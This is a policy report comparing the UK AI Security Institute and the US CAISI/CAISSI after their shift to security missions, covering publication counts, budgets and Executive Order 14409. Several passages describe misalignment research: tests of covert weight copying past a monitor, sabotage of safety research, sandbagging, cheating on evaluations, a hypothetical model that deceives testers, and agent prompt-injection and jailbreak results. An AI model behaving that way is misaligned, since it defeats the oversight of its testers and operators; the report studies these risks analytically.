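The AI Security Institute's published output is the best public evidence of what it works on, because budgets and staff numbers don't show its priorities. The institute lists 97 blog posts from February 2024 to late October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after. The table sorts them by type of risk, using this report's own classification.

Each post counts once, under the main risk named in its title or one-line summary. Misuse covers weapons, crime, cyber-attack and defence, and safeguards against deliberate attackers. Misalignment and loss of control covers sabotage, cheating, self-replication, the oversight and control of AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which DSIT placed there in 2023. The societal category covers persuasion, effects on users and workers, and society's resilience to AI. Posts about several risks, or no particular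 risk, count as general, and most of these cover partnerships, testing methods and software. Some posts lack a date, but the list runs from newest to oldest, so the dates of neighbouring posts show roughly when they appeared.

| Main risk | Before: February 2024 to February 2025 | After: March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 (8%) | 19 (26%) |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
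| Societal effects | 2 (8%) | 7 (10%) |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| General or several risks | 19 (76%) | 28 (39%) |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The "before" column is a weak baseline because only six of its posts name a specific risk. The second period is also longer, at about 20 months against 12. The AI Security Institute shows four early organisational posts on another page but not in the main list, and adding them would only enlarge the general row. Someone else might sort a few posts differently, particularly those on the security of the institute's own systems, but no reasonable sorting would put any in the bias row.

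Counting posts gives a short announcement the same weight as a year of research. It also understates misuse work, because the AI Security Institute holds some of it back. The institute withheld the details of its work on dual-use science (research that could help people make weapons as well as medicines) from *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025.

None of the 97 titles or summaries in the record concerns the armed forces' use of AI, so they don't answer Khlaaf's question about military systems. The institute's civilian testing does seem to be more than superficial. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart. But the institute has formed more of the partnerships that worried Khlaaf, including new agreements with Google DeepMind in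 December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so it may have little choice but to make such agreements.

### Misalignment work grew

On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, the institute published its approach to technical solutions "for misuse and loss of control", which contradicted Meyer's suggestion that it had turned away from AI running amok. Its research agenda, published in May, named six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems team was to study whether AI systems could get around the measures people use to control them, and "the propensity of these models to engage in severely misaligned actions".

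According to the agenda, the team first mapped the ways control might fail, partly with fault tree analysis, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation that traces how small failures combine into an accident. It then broke each dangerous ability into smaller skills and built a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks. Its benchmark for self-replication had 50 such tasks. One checked whether a model could copy out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing.

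These are capability tests, and a model that passes them may never try to do such things. Later work came closer to measuring what models tend to do. In November 2025 the institute reported on alignment tests of three Anthropic models, including one Anthropic had not yet released. In April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research and a study of when and why models act against their users' intentions. It also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

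Grants are another sign of commitment. In February 2026, the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with outside partners, announced its first 60 research projects and total funding of £27 million. That total includes the partners' money, so the UK government spent less, but it is still far larger than the £5 million Challenge Fund that the government launched after the renaming for research on AI security threats such as misuse and the failure of critical systems.

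Security work seems to have helped the study of misalignment in some cases. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which were meant to measure hacking skill. Its August 2026 report on unsanctioned actions by AI agents also came from a routine cyber evaluation. The May 2025 agenda had already included plans for the autonomy and cyber teams to work together on whether an AI system could break into a developer's network and take model weights. In the multitask model, these are cases where g is negative, so effort on misuse makes effort on misalignment easier.

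The institute also kept publishing on misalignment under Beaumont, its director from GCHQ, contrary to what some expected. Of its 18 misalignment posts since the renaming, 12 appeared between October 2025 and July 2026, while he was in charge. Researchers had probably begun some of this work before he arrived, so he may not deserve much credit for it.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this growth. First, AI agents became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, so an institute that had kept "safety" in its name would surely have done more on misalignment too, and might have done more than this one. Second, eight of the 18 posts are about monitoring, overseeing or containing AI systems, which is roughly what one would expect from people who think of a misaligned model as an insider threat. The Alignment Project provides some balance by funding outside research on how to make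 systems behave as intended in the first place.

The institute also has limited means of acting on its misalignment research. It can warn a company about a fault and advise ministers, but as Transformer noted in July 2026, it has no direct regulatory powers. It had none under its old name either.

### Societal research continued on a smaller scale

Contrary to what Meyer wrote, the institute continued its societal research after the renaming, though it has published far less on societal topics than on misuse or misalignment. Two of the six areas in its May 2025 agenda were societal, and the institute still listed both as research areas in June 2026.

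Persuasion has been the most prominent topic. In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's study of what makes conversational AI persuasive, which had more than 76,000 participants. According to Beaumont, it was the institute's first paper in the journal. A few months earlier the institute had reported on a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters who use them for political information.

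Persuasion is a poor test of whether a security body neglects harms that involve no adversary, since a hostile state might well use a chatbot to sway an election. The institute's research agenda defined human influence as a risk from AI "being used to manipulate, persuade, deceive", which implies a manipulator. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, is a better test because it can occur without anyone intending it. In April 2026 the institute published a paper showing that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. Two months later it released a five-language benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

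The institute has also given some attention to emotional reliance on chatbots. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Security Institute*, cites a Guardian report of research finding that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support. The Guardian published the report on 18 December 2025, the day the institute launched its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The figure shows how common the practice is, not whether it harms people, but the subject would be an odd one for an agency concerned only with adversaries. So would the subject of a pilot study, published in February 2026 with the government's Future of Work Unit, on how much AI speeds up common workplace tasks.

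The renaming probably increased work on some domestic harms that people cause deliberately, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which the criminal misuse team studies. Since 2025 the institute has published a framework for measuring how much AI helps people commit fraud, an account of how AI might enable future crimes, and its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

Privacy, which was on DSIT's 2023 list, has received less attention. The closest match among the 72 later posts is a joint international test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information. The institute also runs a grant programme on "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on wider society. The programme opened in October 2024 with awards of up to £200,000 and continued after the renaming, with 20 winners in April 2025. Those 20 awards total at most £4 million, a fraction of the Alignment Project's funding.

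### Bias work had hardly begun

The critics and the government disagreed most sharply about bias, and each side was partly right. Birtwistle was right that the government had withdrawn a commitment. DSIT's 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for the institute's tests, and Sunak had mentioned bias. Meyer noted that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. The spokesperson's claim that bias had "never" been a priority is hard to reconcile with this record.

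Hogarth's account fits the published work better. None of the institute's 25 posts before the renaming mentions bias in its title or summary. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents, and the effectiveness of safeguards. They did not cover societal impacts, one of the four areas in the 2023 plan. A count based on titles and summaries would miss a bias test inside a broader post, such as the February 2024 account of the institute's approach to evaluations, which included some demonstrations. Bias was still at most a small part of the institute's output, and the renaming ended a promise to work on it more than it ended existing work.

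The decision is weaker evidence for crowding out than it first appears. A minister ruled the subject out, whereas the multitask model would predict that cyber work gradually drew staff away from a bias team. He may have had reasons unrelated to security. The government had already favoured other bodies for this work in 2023, and if Meyer is right, ministers also wanted to stay on good terms with Washington. The institute's criteria for choosing topics also suggest a reason other than security. They favour risks that the most advanced models make much worse, and a biased hiring tool doesn't need a frontier model.

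But a security mission did make the exclusion easier to justify. Kyle could present bias as a distraction from keeping the country safe, an argument that would have been awkward for a body called a safety institute. An explicit exclusion is also harder to reverse than ordinary neglect. Institute researchers who found that frontier models discriminate when screening job applicants would now have a reason not to pursue the subject.

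How much this matters depends on whether anyone else does the work. In his letter, Kyle relied on DSIT to do it, but that department no longer exists. In its account of the July 2026 reorganisation, the government assigns online safety and misinformation to the culture department but does not specify who will take over the fairness and assurance programmes that Kyle cited.

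## The US AI Safety Institute's change into CAISI and CAISSI

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, less than four months after the UK renamed its own institute. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like the UK institute, it received a narrower remit centred on security, but during 2026 it also lost two directors, much of its freedom to publish and most of its influence. The signs of neglect are stronger than in the UK. Their cause is harder to identify, because the government that gave the centre its security mission also wanted less regulation and disliked the phrase "AI safety".

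### The institute under Biden

The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The department wanted it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers a place to study emerging risks and known harms. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

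NIST also addressed discrimination and privacy, though mostly outside the institute. Its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023, includes privacy and the management of harmful bias among the qualities of a trustworthy system.

The institute's testing leaned towards national security from early on. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. Although he was best known for research on misalignment, the department asked him to test frontier models mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security.

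According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) in November 2024. Its first members included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. They were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. The announcement did not name loss of control, though its list of areas was open-ended. The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies.

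A comparison that starts in June 2025 would therefore wrongly attribute the focus on security to the Trump administration. The institute already had that focus, and the administration removed most of the institute's other responsibilities.

### Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan

When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June 2025, he criticised the use of national security as a pretext for regulation but also made it the centre's main test. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that the centre would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

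The department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the centre to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in them. Abroad, the centre would argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Testing would remain voluntary for companies, and the centre would be their main point of contact in government.

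The words "such as" left room for other risks, but "demonstrable" was a difficult standard for misalignment to meet in 2025. Officials could point to a model that helped someone write malicious code, whereas severe loss of control had never happened. The statement mentioned "covert, malicious behavior", which would fairly describe a badly misaligned system, but only in connection with adversaries' AI. This resembles the misplaced blame that Deudney feared a security frame would produce.

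In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the Risk Management Framework. The instruction did not mention privacy or consumer harm, and it did not require NIST to delete every reference to bias. But it made discrimination a politically risky subject for NIST staff, and the White House did not need a security argument to justify the instruction.

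The plan treated misalignment differently. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), the control of AI systems and robustness against attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation, but the recommendation did not commit any money. Armed forces need weapons and software that work as instructed, so a defence department has its own reason to care about misaligned systems.

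The plan also covers accidents to some extent. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for a NIST workshop, quotes the plan's advice to prepare for AI failures so that "the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". Such failures can happen without an attacker, but the focus on critical infrastructure would leave out most accidents that happen to ordinary users.

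### What the centre tested

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the renamed centre continued testing. Some observers had expected it to give up safety testing and promote AI instead. Much of the centre's best-known work concerned Chinese models.

The first major example was a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards), the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American comparison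 models. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

The centre followed with a second DeepSeek evaluation in May 2026 and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier. Its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but it resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested.

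The centre also evaluated American models, but the public saw much less of that work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified settings. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The original agreements covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks.

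The centre also took on some civilian work. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase. NIST has also published reports on monitoring AI systems after release and on the statistics of testing them. This work could help catch accidents and biased outputs, but catching them was not its stated purpose.

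### Whether it tested misalignment

The key findings of the first DeepSeek evaluation and the GLM-5.2 assessment include no test of whether a model would deceive its operators, evade oversight or take a harmful shortcut unprompted. Most of the tests measure what a model can do, or how well it resists a person trying to exploit it. Counting the Chinese government's narratives in a model's answers does measure a tendency, but that tendency matters to the centre because of a foreign adversary.

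The roughly 40 unpublished or partly published evaluations might include such tests. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, so the centre had at least one person who knew how to design them. But the available detail suggests an emphasis on capability. The Decoder reports that developers supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards. These are useful for measuring the most help an attacker could get, but less useful for learning how the released version tends to behave.

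One post on the centre's research blog, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, comes closer. It is about agents that find illegitimate ways to pass a test. The centre is interested in cheating largely because it makes scores misleading. But cheating is a standard example of misalignment, and the UK institute also came across it through its cyber evaluations.

The best evidence that security-led oversight would not neglect misalignment is a set of ten voluntary practices for AI developers, released in October 2026. CAISSI wrote them with two security agencies, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance concerns agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. It advises developers to watch for unexpected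 activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. The guidance was unusually direct about misalignment for a US government document.

The guidance covers what to do once a model has misbehaved during training or testing. It does not help developers predict misbehavior or change how they train the model. This is a natural limitation, since the guidance adapts existing cybersecurity procedures.

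NIST is considering a broader approach. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that an update to NIST's main incident guidance may have one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part, which would cover harms without an attacker, is less certain. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists malfunctions and unintended actions among the harms responders must handle ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence").

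Testing methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a check on an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, and that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Even a well-funded centre with a broad remit would have found testing agents hard.

### The decline of 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a frontier AI researcher formerly at Anthropic, was the centre's director for four days before the White House reportedly forced him out. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised he had worked at Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

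His successor was Chris Fall, a scientist who had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and led the Energy Department's Office of Science. His career would have suited an agency with a security mission. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

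In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, it gave no explanation.

The centre's work changed most in June. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA and other security bodies in charge of classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre also had little say when the government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models that month, although it seems to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier.

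Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the pause. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, and the centre to publish where possible. He defended openness on security grounds and did not mention misalignment or harm to consumers.

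The centre still released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, despite the pause. Fall's resignation, after about three months in the post, became public three days later. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating software vulnerability reports across the government, and had left the centre out.

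The name changed again in the autumn, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) used the new term by 30 September. This second renaming barely altered the centre's mission. The text in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly the same as Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

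On 12 October, CNA carried a report from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money.

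The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is a little too broad, because the centre published the GLM-5.2 assessment in July and the guidance on misbehaving agents in October. It had largely stopped reporting publicly on how individual models performed, especially American ones. In late November, the newest item in the news section of the centre's page was still the July assessment.

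### The budget

News reports give different figures for the centre's budget. The Associated Press reports the annual allocation of $10 million. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

The loan also explains most of the difference between Transformer's and the Associated Press's comparisons with the UK. At $1.33 to the pound, the UK institute's stated budget of £66 million is about $88 million, almost six times $15 million, which is Transformer's ratio. The £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 is about $80 million, eight times $10 million, which fits the Associated Press's ratio. The UK body also had more than three times as many staff as the US one.

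Congress has considered increasing the centre's funding. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million, more than the UK spends. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law but could authorise only $20 million because the House Appropriations Committee set a limit. The security mission has attracted interest in Congress, but far less money than a defence programme would normally receive.

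### Separating the causes

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He said this overshadowed risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He is right that the two happened together, but so did at least three other changes.

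The first was deregulation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the 2025 renaming to a wider effort to loosen federal oversight, in which companies volunteer their models for review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's anti-regulatory stance with the need to manage cyber risks, and criticises it for gutting agencies.

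The label "AI safety" also met open hostility. In February 2025 the vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The institute's name was therefore a liability before its mission changed. Finally, the centre had little money and few staff, so it would have had to leave most subjects alone whatever its mission.

The table gives a judgement on which cause best explains each change, and compares the UK.

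| Change in the US | Likeliest cause | What happened in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of references to diversity and misinformation | Political hostility to the subjects | Ministers excluded bias, perhaps partly to please Washington |
| Tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks | Security mission, already strong under Biden | Similar focus, alongside a large misalignment programme |
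| Few published tests of misalignment | Small budget, with a narrow remit | Published work grew, on a much larger budget |
| Removal of Burns | Dispute with Anthropic | Scientific leaders stayed in post |
| Pause in public reports on models | Security agencies' new lead, perhaps also a wish to shield companies | Publication continued, with some sensitive details withheld |
| Staff move closer to the White House | Struggle for control inside the government | Ministers moved the institute to the Cabinet Office |

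The security mission best explains the pause in publication. The pause came within days of an order that created a classified process, and officials reportedly tied it to that order. But the later release of the GLM-5.2 assessment complicates this explanation, because officials who only wanted to keep dangerous details secret could have removed them from every report, whether on an American or a Chinese model, and published the rest. An exception for a Chinese competitor is also consistent with a government wanting to protect its own companies from bad publicity, although a single exception is weak evidence.

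The security mission is a poor explanation for the treatment of discrimination. The White House objected to the subject across the government, and NIST's framework had never been a security document. A purely civilian NIST under the same president would very probably have received the same instruction. The UK's exclusion of bias may not be independent evidence, because it may have been partly a response to American policy.

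For misalignment, the UK comparison is more informative. The UK institute also received a security mission, and a former intelligence official ran it for a year, yet its published work on misalignment grew. A security mission does not by itself stop such work. Funding is an obvious difference between the two countries, but the UK also had steadier scientific leadership, more influence across government and ministers who were less hostile to the work. Two countries are too few to show how much each of these mattered.

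The US centre's choice of subjects is still some evidence of crowding out. A handful of specialists spent part of their time comparing the abilities and security of Chinese models, as Lutnick had instructed, which left less time to study how American models behave when nobody is attacking them. With a budget like the UK's, the centre might have done both.

The competing mission was also commercial. Lutnick wanted the centre to promote American industry, and the Commerce Department exists to encourage economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the energy, state or war department (the Pentagon's new name), partly because the Commerce Department's focus on growth might conflict with prioritising safety. However, two of those three departments have large security missions of their own.

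## US security agencies in the lead: Executive Order 14409 and the Super Intelligence Force

The UK and US institutes are civilian bodies with a security mission. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, went further by letting the director of the NSA decide which AI models need special handling before release. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force on AI policy as a whole. This is the most direct test so far of whether security agencies neglect other harms, although it has run for only about six months and much of it is secret.

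### How section 3 of the order works

Most of the order is about defending computer networks. The policy statement in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers hardening government and private systems against "external threats" and stopping adversaries from stealing American technology. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave three departments 60 days to set up a review: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

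1. The departments build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model needs special handling.
2. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

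The benchmark is a capability test. Section 3 doesn't ask for any propensity tests.

NIST, whose AI centre had been running the government's voluntary evaluations, has only a consultative role. The three departments must consult it, through the Commerce Department, when they design the benchmark and the access arrangements. When the NSA director makes a designation, he must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but he need not consult NIST.

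The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a US technology policy group, pointed out that this covers only part of the process. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes his post: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

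The NSA's lead may be less complete in practice than on paper. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. The order specifies who designates a model but not who runs each review, so both accounts could be right.

### Three hypothetical models

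Imagine three new models. The hacking model is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws. The deceptive model is poor at hacking, but it hides its mistakes from its testers and behaves well when it recognises a test. The lending model scores loan applications for a bank and gives women lower scores than men with the same finances.

The order's drafters clearly had something like the hacking model in mind. Such a model would do well on the benchmark, the NSA director would designate it, and the government would ask its developer for early access, which the developer could refuse. If the developer agreed, an electricity company might use the model to find and fix holes in its own software before criminals got a similar tool. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that refusals, narrow criteria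 or too short a review could leave gaps.

The deceptive model would probably go unnoticed. Its hacking score would fall below the threshold, so the NSA would not designate it and the government would have no 30-day window to study its behaviour. Its developer could volunteer the model for assessment, but the result would depend only on its cyber capabilities.

The NSA does have one reason to look for deception. Its benchmark works only if models try their best, so a model with strong hacking skills that deliberately underperformed would escape designation. The agency therefore needs ways to detect sandbagging, and anything it learned would also help people who study misalignment. In the terms of the multitask model, work on one task would make work on the other easier. But the NSA would be looking only for deception about hacking skill, and the deceptive model in this example has no hacking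 skill to hide.

Defenders of the order could also argue that the models that could do the most damage by deceiving people are probably the most capable ones, which tend to be good at hacking too. The NSA would designate them for their hacking skills, and government testers could then check them for deception as well, since nothing in section 3 forbids it. This is a good argument, but it depends on testers choosing to run checks that the order does not require, within 30 days and under whatever limits on "use" the developer has negotiated. It also assumes that dangerous models are good at hacking, when a model with modest cyber skills might still mislead a hospital's staff or sabotage a research project.

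*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on misbehaving agents that the NSA wrote with NIST and CISA, comes closer to covering the deceptive model. Under this guidance, deceiving testers would count as a "control incident" if it undermined human oversight. However, the guidance relies on developers to detect and report incidents, and a developer whom the model had deceived would not know there was an incident to report.

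The lending model would pass through every step unnoticed. It has no hacking ability, and its fault might not show until a bank used it on real applicants, after any pre-release review. If the bank had instead built its scoring tool on a powerful general model, the NSA might well have designated that model, but the reviewers would have been testing its hacking ability and would have had no loan records to examine. The order mentions banks only in a provision to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

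The order doesn't weaken the laws that already apply to the lending model, though. Its general provisions preserve every agency's existing powers, so a civil-rights or consumer regulator could still act against the bank. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

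### The August framework

The departments had until 1 August to finish the framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Stanciuc describes the tests as assessments of what models could do in a cyberattack. The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

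The framework may not have been final. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington on 4 August to go through the current draft. They discussed holding another event about it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

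Outsiders therefore can't check whether the departments went beyond the order and added tests of how models behave. They may have, particularly as the meeting was only weeks after OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face. But the order called only for tests of cyber capability, and the official account describes nothing else.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government took its strongest action against an AI model outside the framework. In June it placed export controls, which the Commerce Department administers, on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini writes that this "effectively" took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company rereleased them.

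Only weeks after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the government showed that it had another way to stop a release. This makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary, because a company that refuses early access must consider what else the government might do. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to examine how the action against Anthropic affects compliance.

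The government was responding to what a model could help people do. The Congressional Research Service describes the affected model as one "showing advanced cyber capabilities", and the government acted about a month before the Hugging Face breach. The case doesn't show that officials would ignore a misaligned model, because they hadn't yet faced such a clear example of one. They could plausibly describe a system that evades human control as a threat to national security, but it's much harder to imagine them imposing export controls on the lending model.

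### Defenders and critics of the order's scope

The order's best-known defender, White House AI adviser David Sacks, was mainly interested in speed. According to Breaking Defense, he called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. His argument supports a light review regardless of what the review covers.

The narrow scope is also defensible, because AI hacking is an urgent risk and fairly easy to test for. Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company held back its release so that 150 organisations could start repairing them. A review of every kind of harm would have taken far longer than 60 days to design, and the NSA would be a strange choice to run it.

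Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the cyber measures by themselves. She heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, and criticizes the order for covering only cyber risks and omitting privacy, civil liberties and public safety. She also worries that the NSA will gain early access to systems trained on vast amounts of data about ordinary citizens. She would have preferred an order that set a robust public standard for evaluating AI systems.

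In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. She also objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. She recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. These changes would make the hacking test more reliable but would not help anyone notice the deceptive model or the lending model.

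Hickok's objection is right about the order, but the order didn't cause most of the gap she describes. Trump revoked President Biden's broader AI order in January 2025, 17 months before he gave the NSA its new role. The Congressional Research Service places the 2026 order in an "apparent shift" from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to AI security. That shift was under way before the NSA took the lead. Trump would probably not have ordered a review of discriminatory models even if NIST had been in charge.

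Misalignment appears elsewhere in US security policy. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the government's own use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The agencies evidently care whether AI systems obey their operators, at least for the systems they use themselves. Elbe similarly worried that states responding to HIV/AIDS would protect their armed forces and elites first. The memorandum also aims to speed up the adoption of AI, which may leave less time to check it.

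### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has a much wider remit than the order. Trump announced it on 4 October and told it to coordinate the whole government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice-President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

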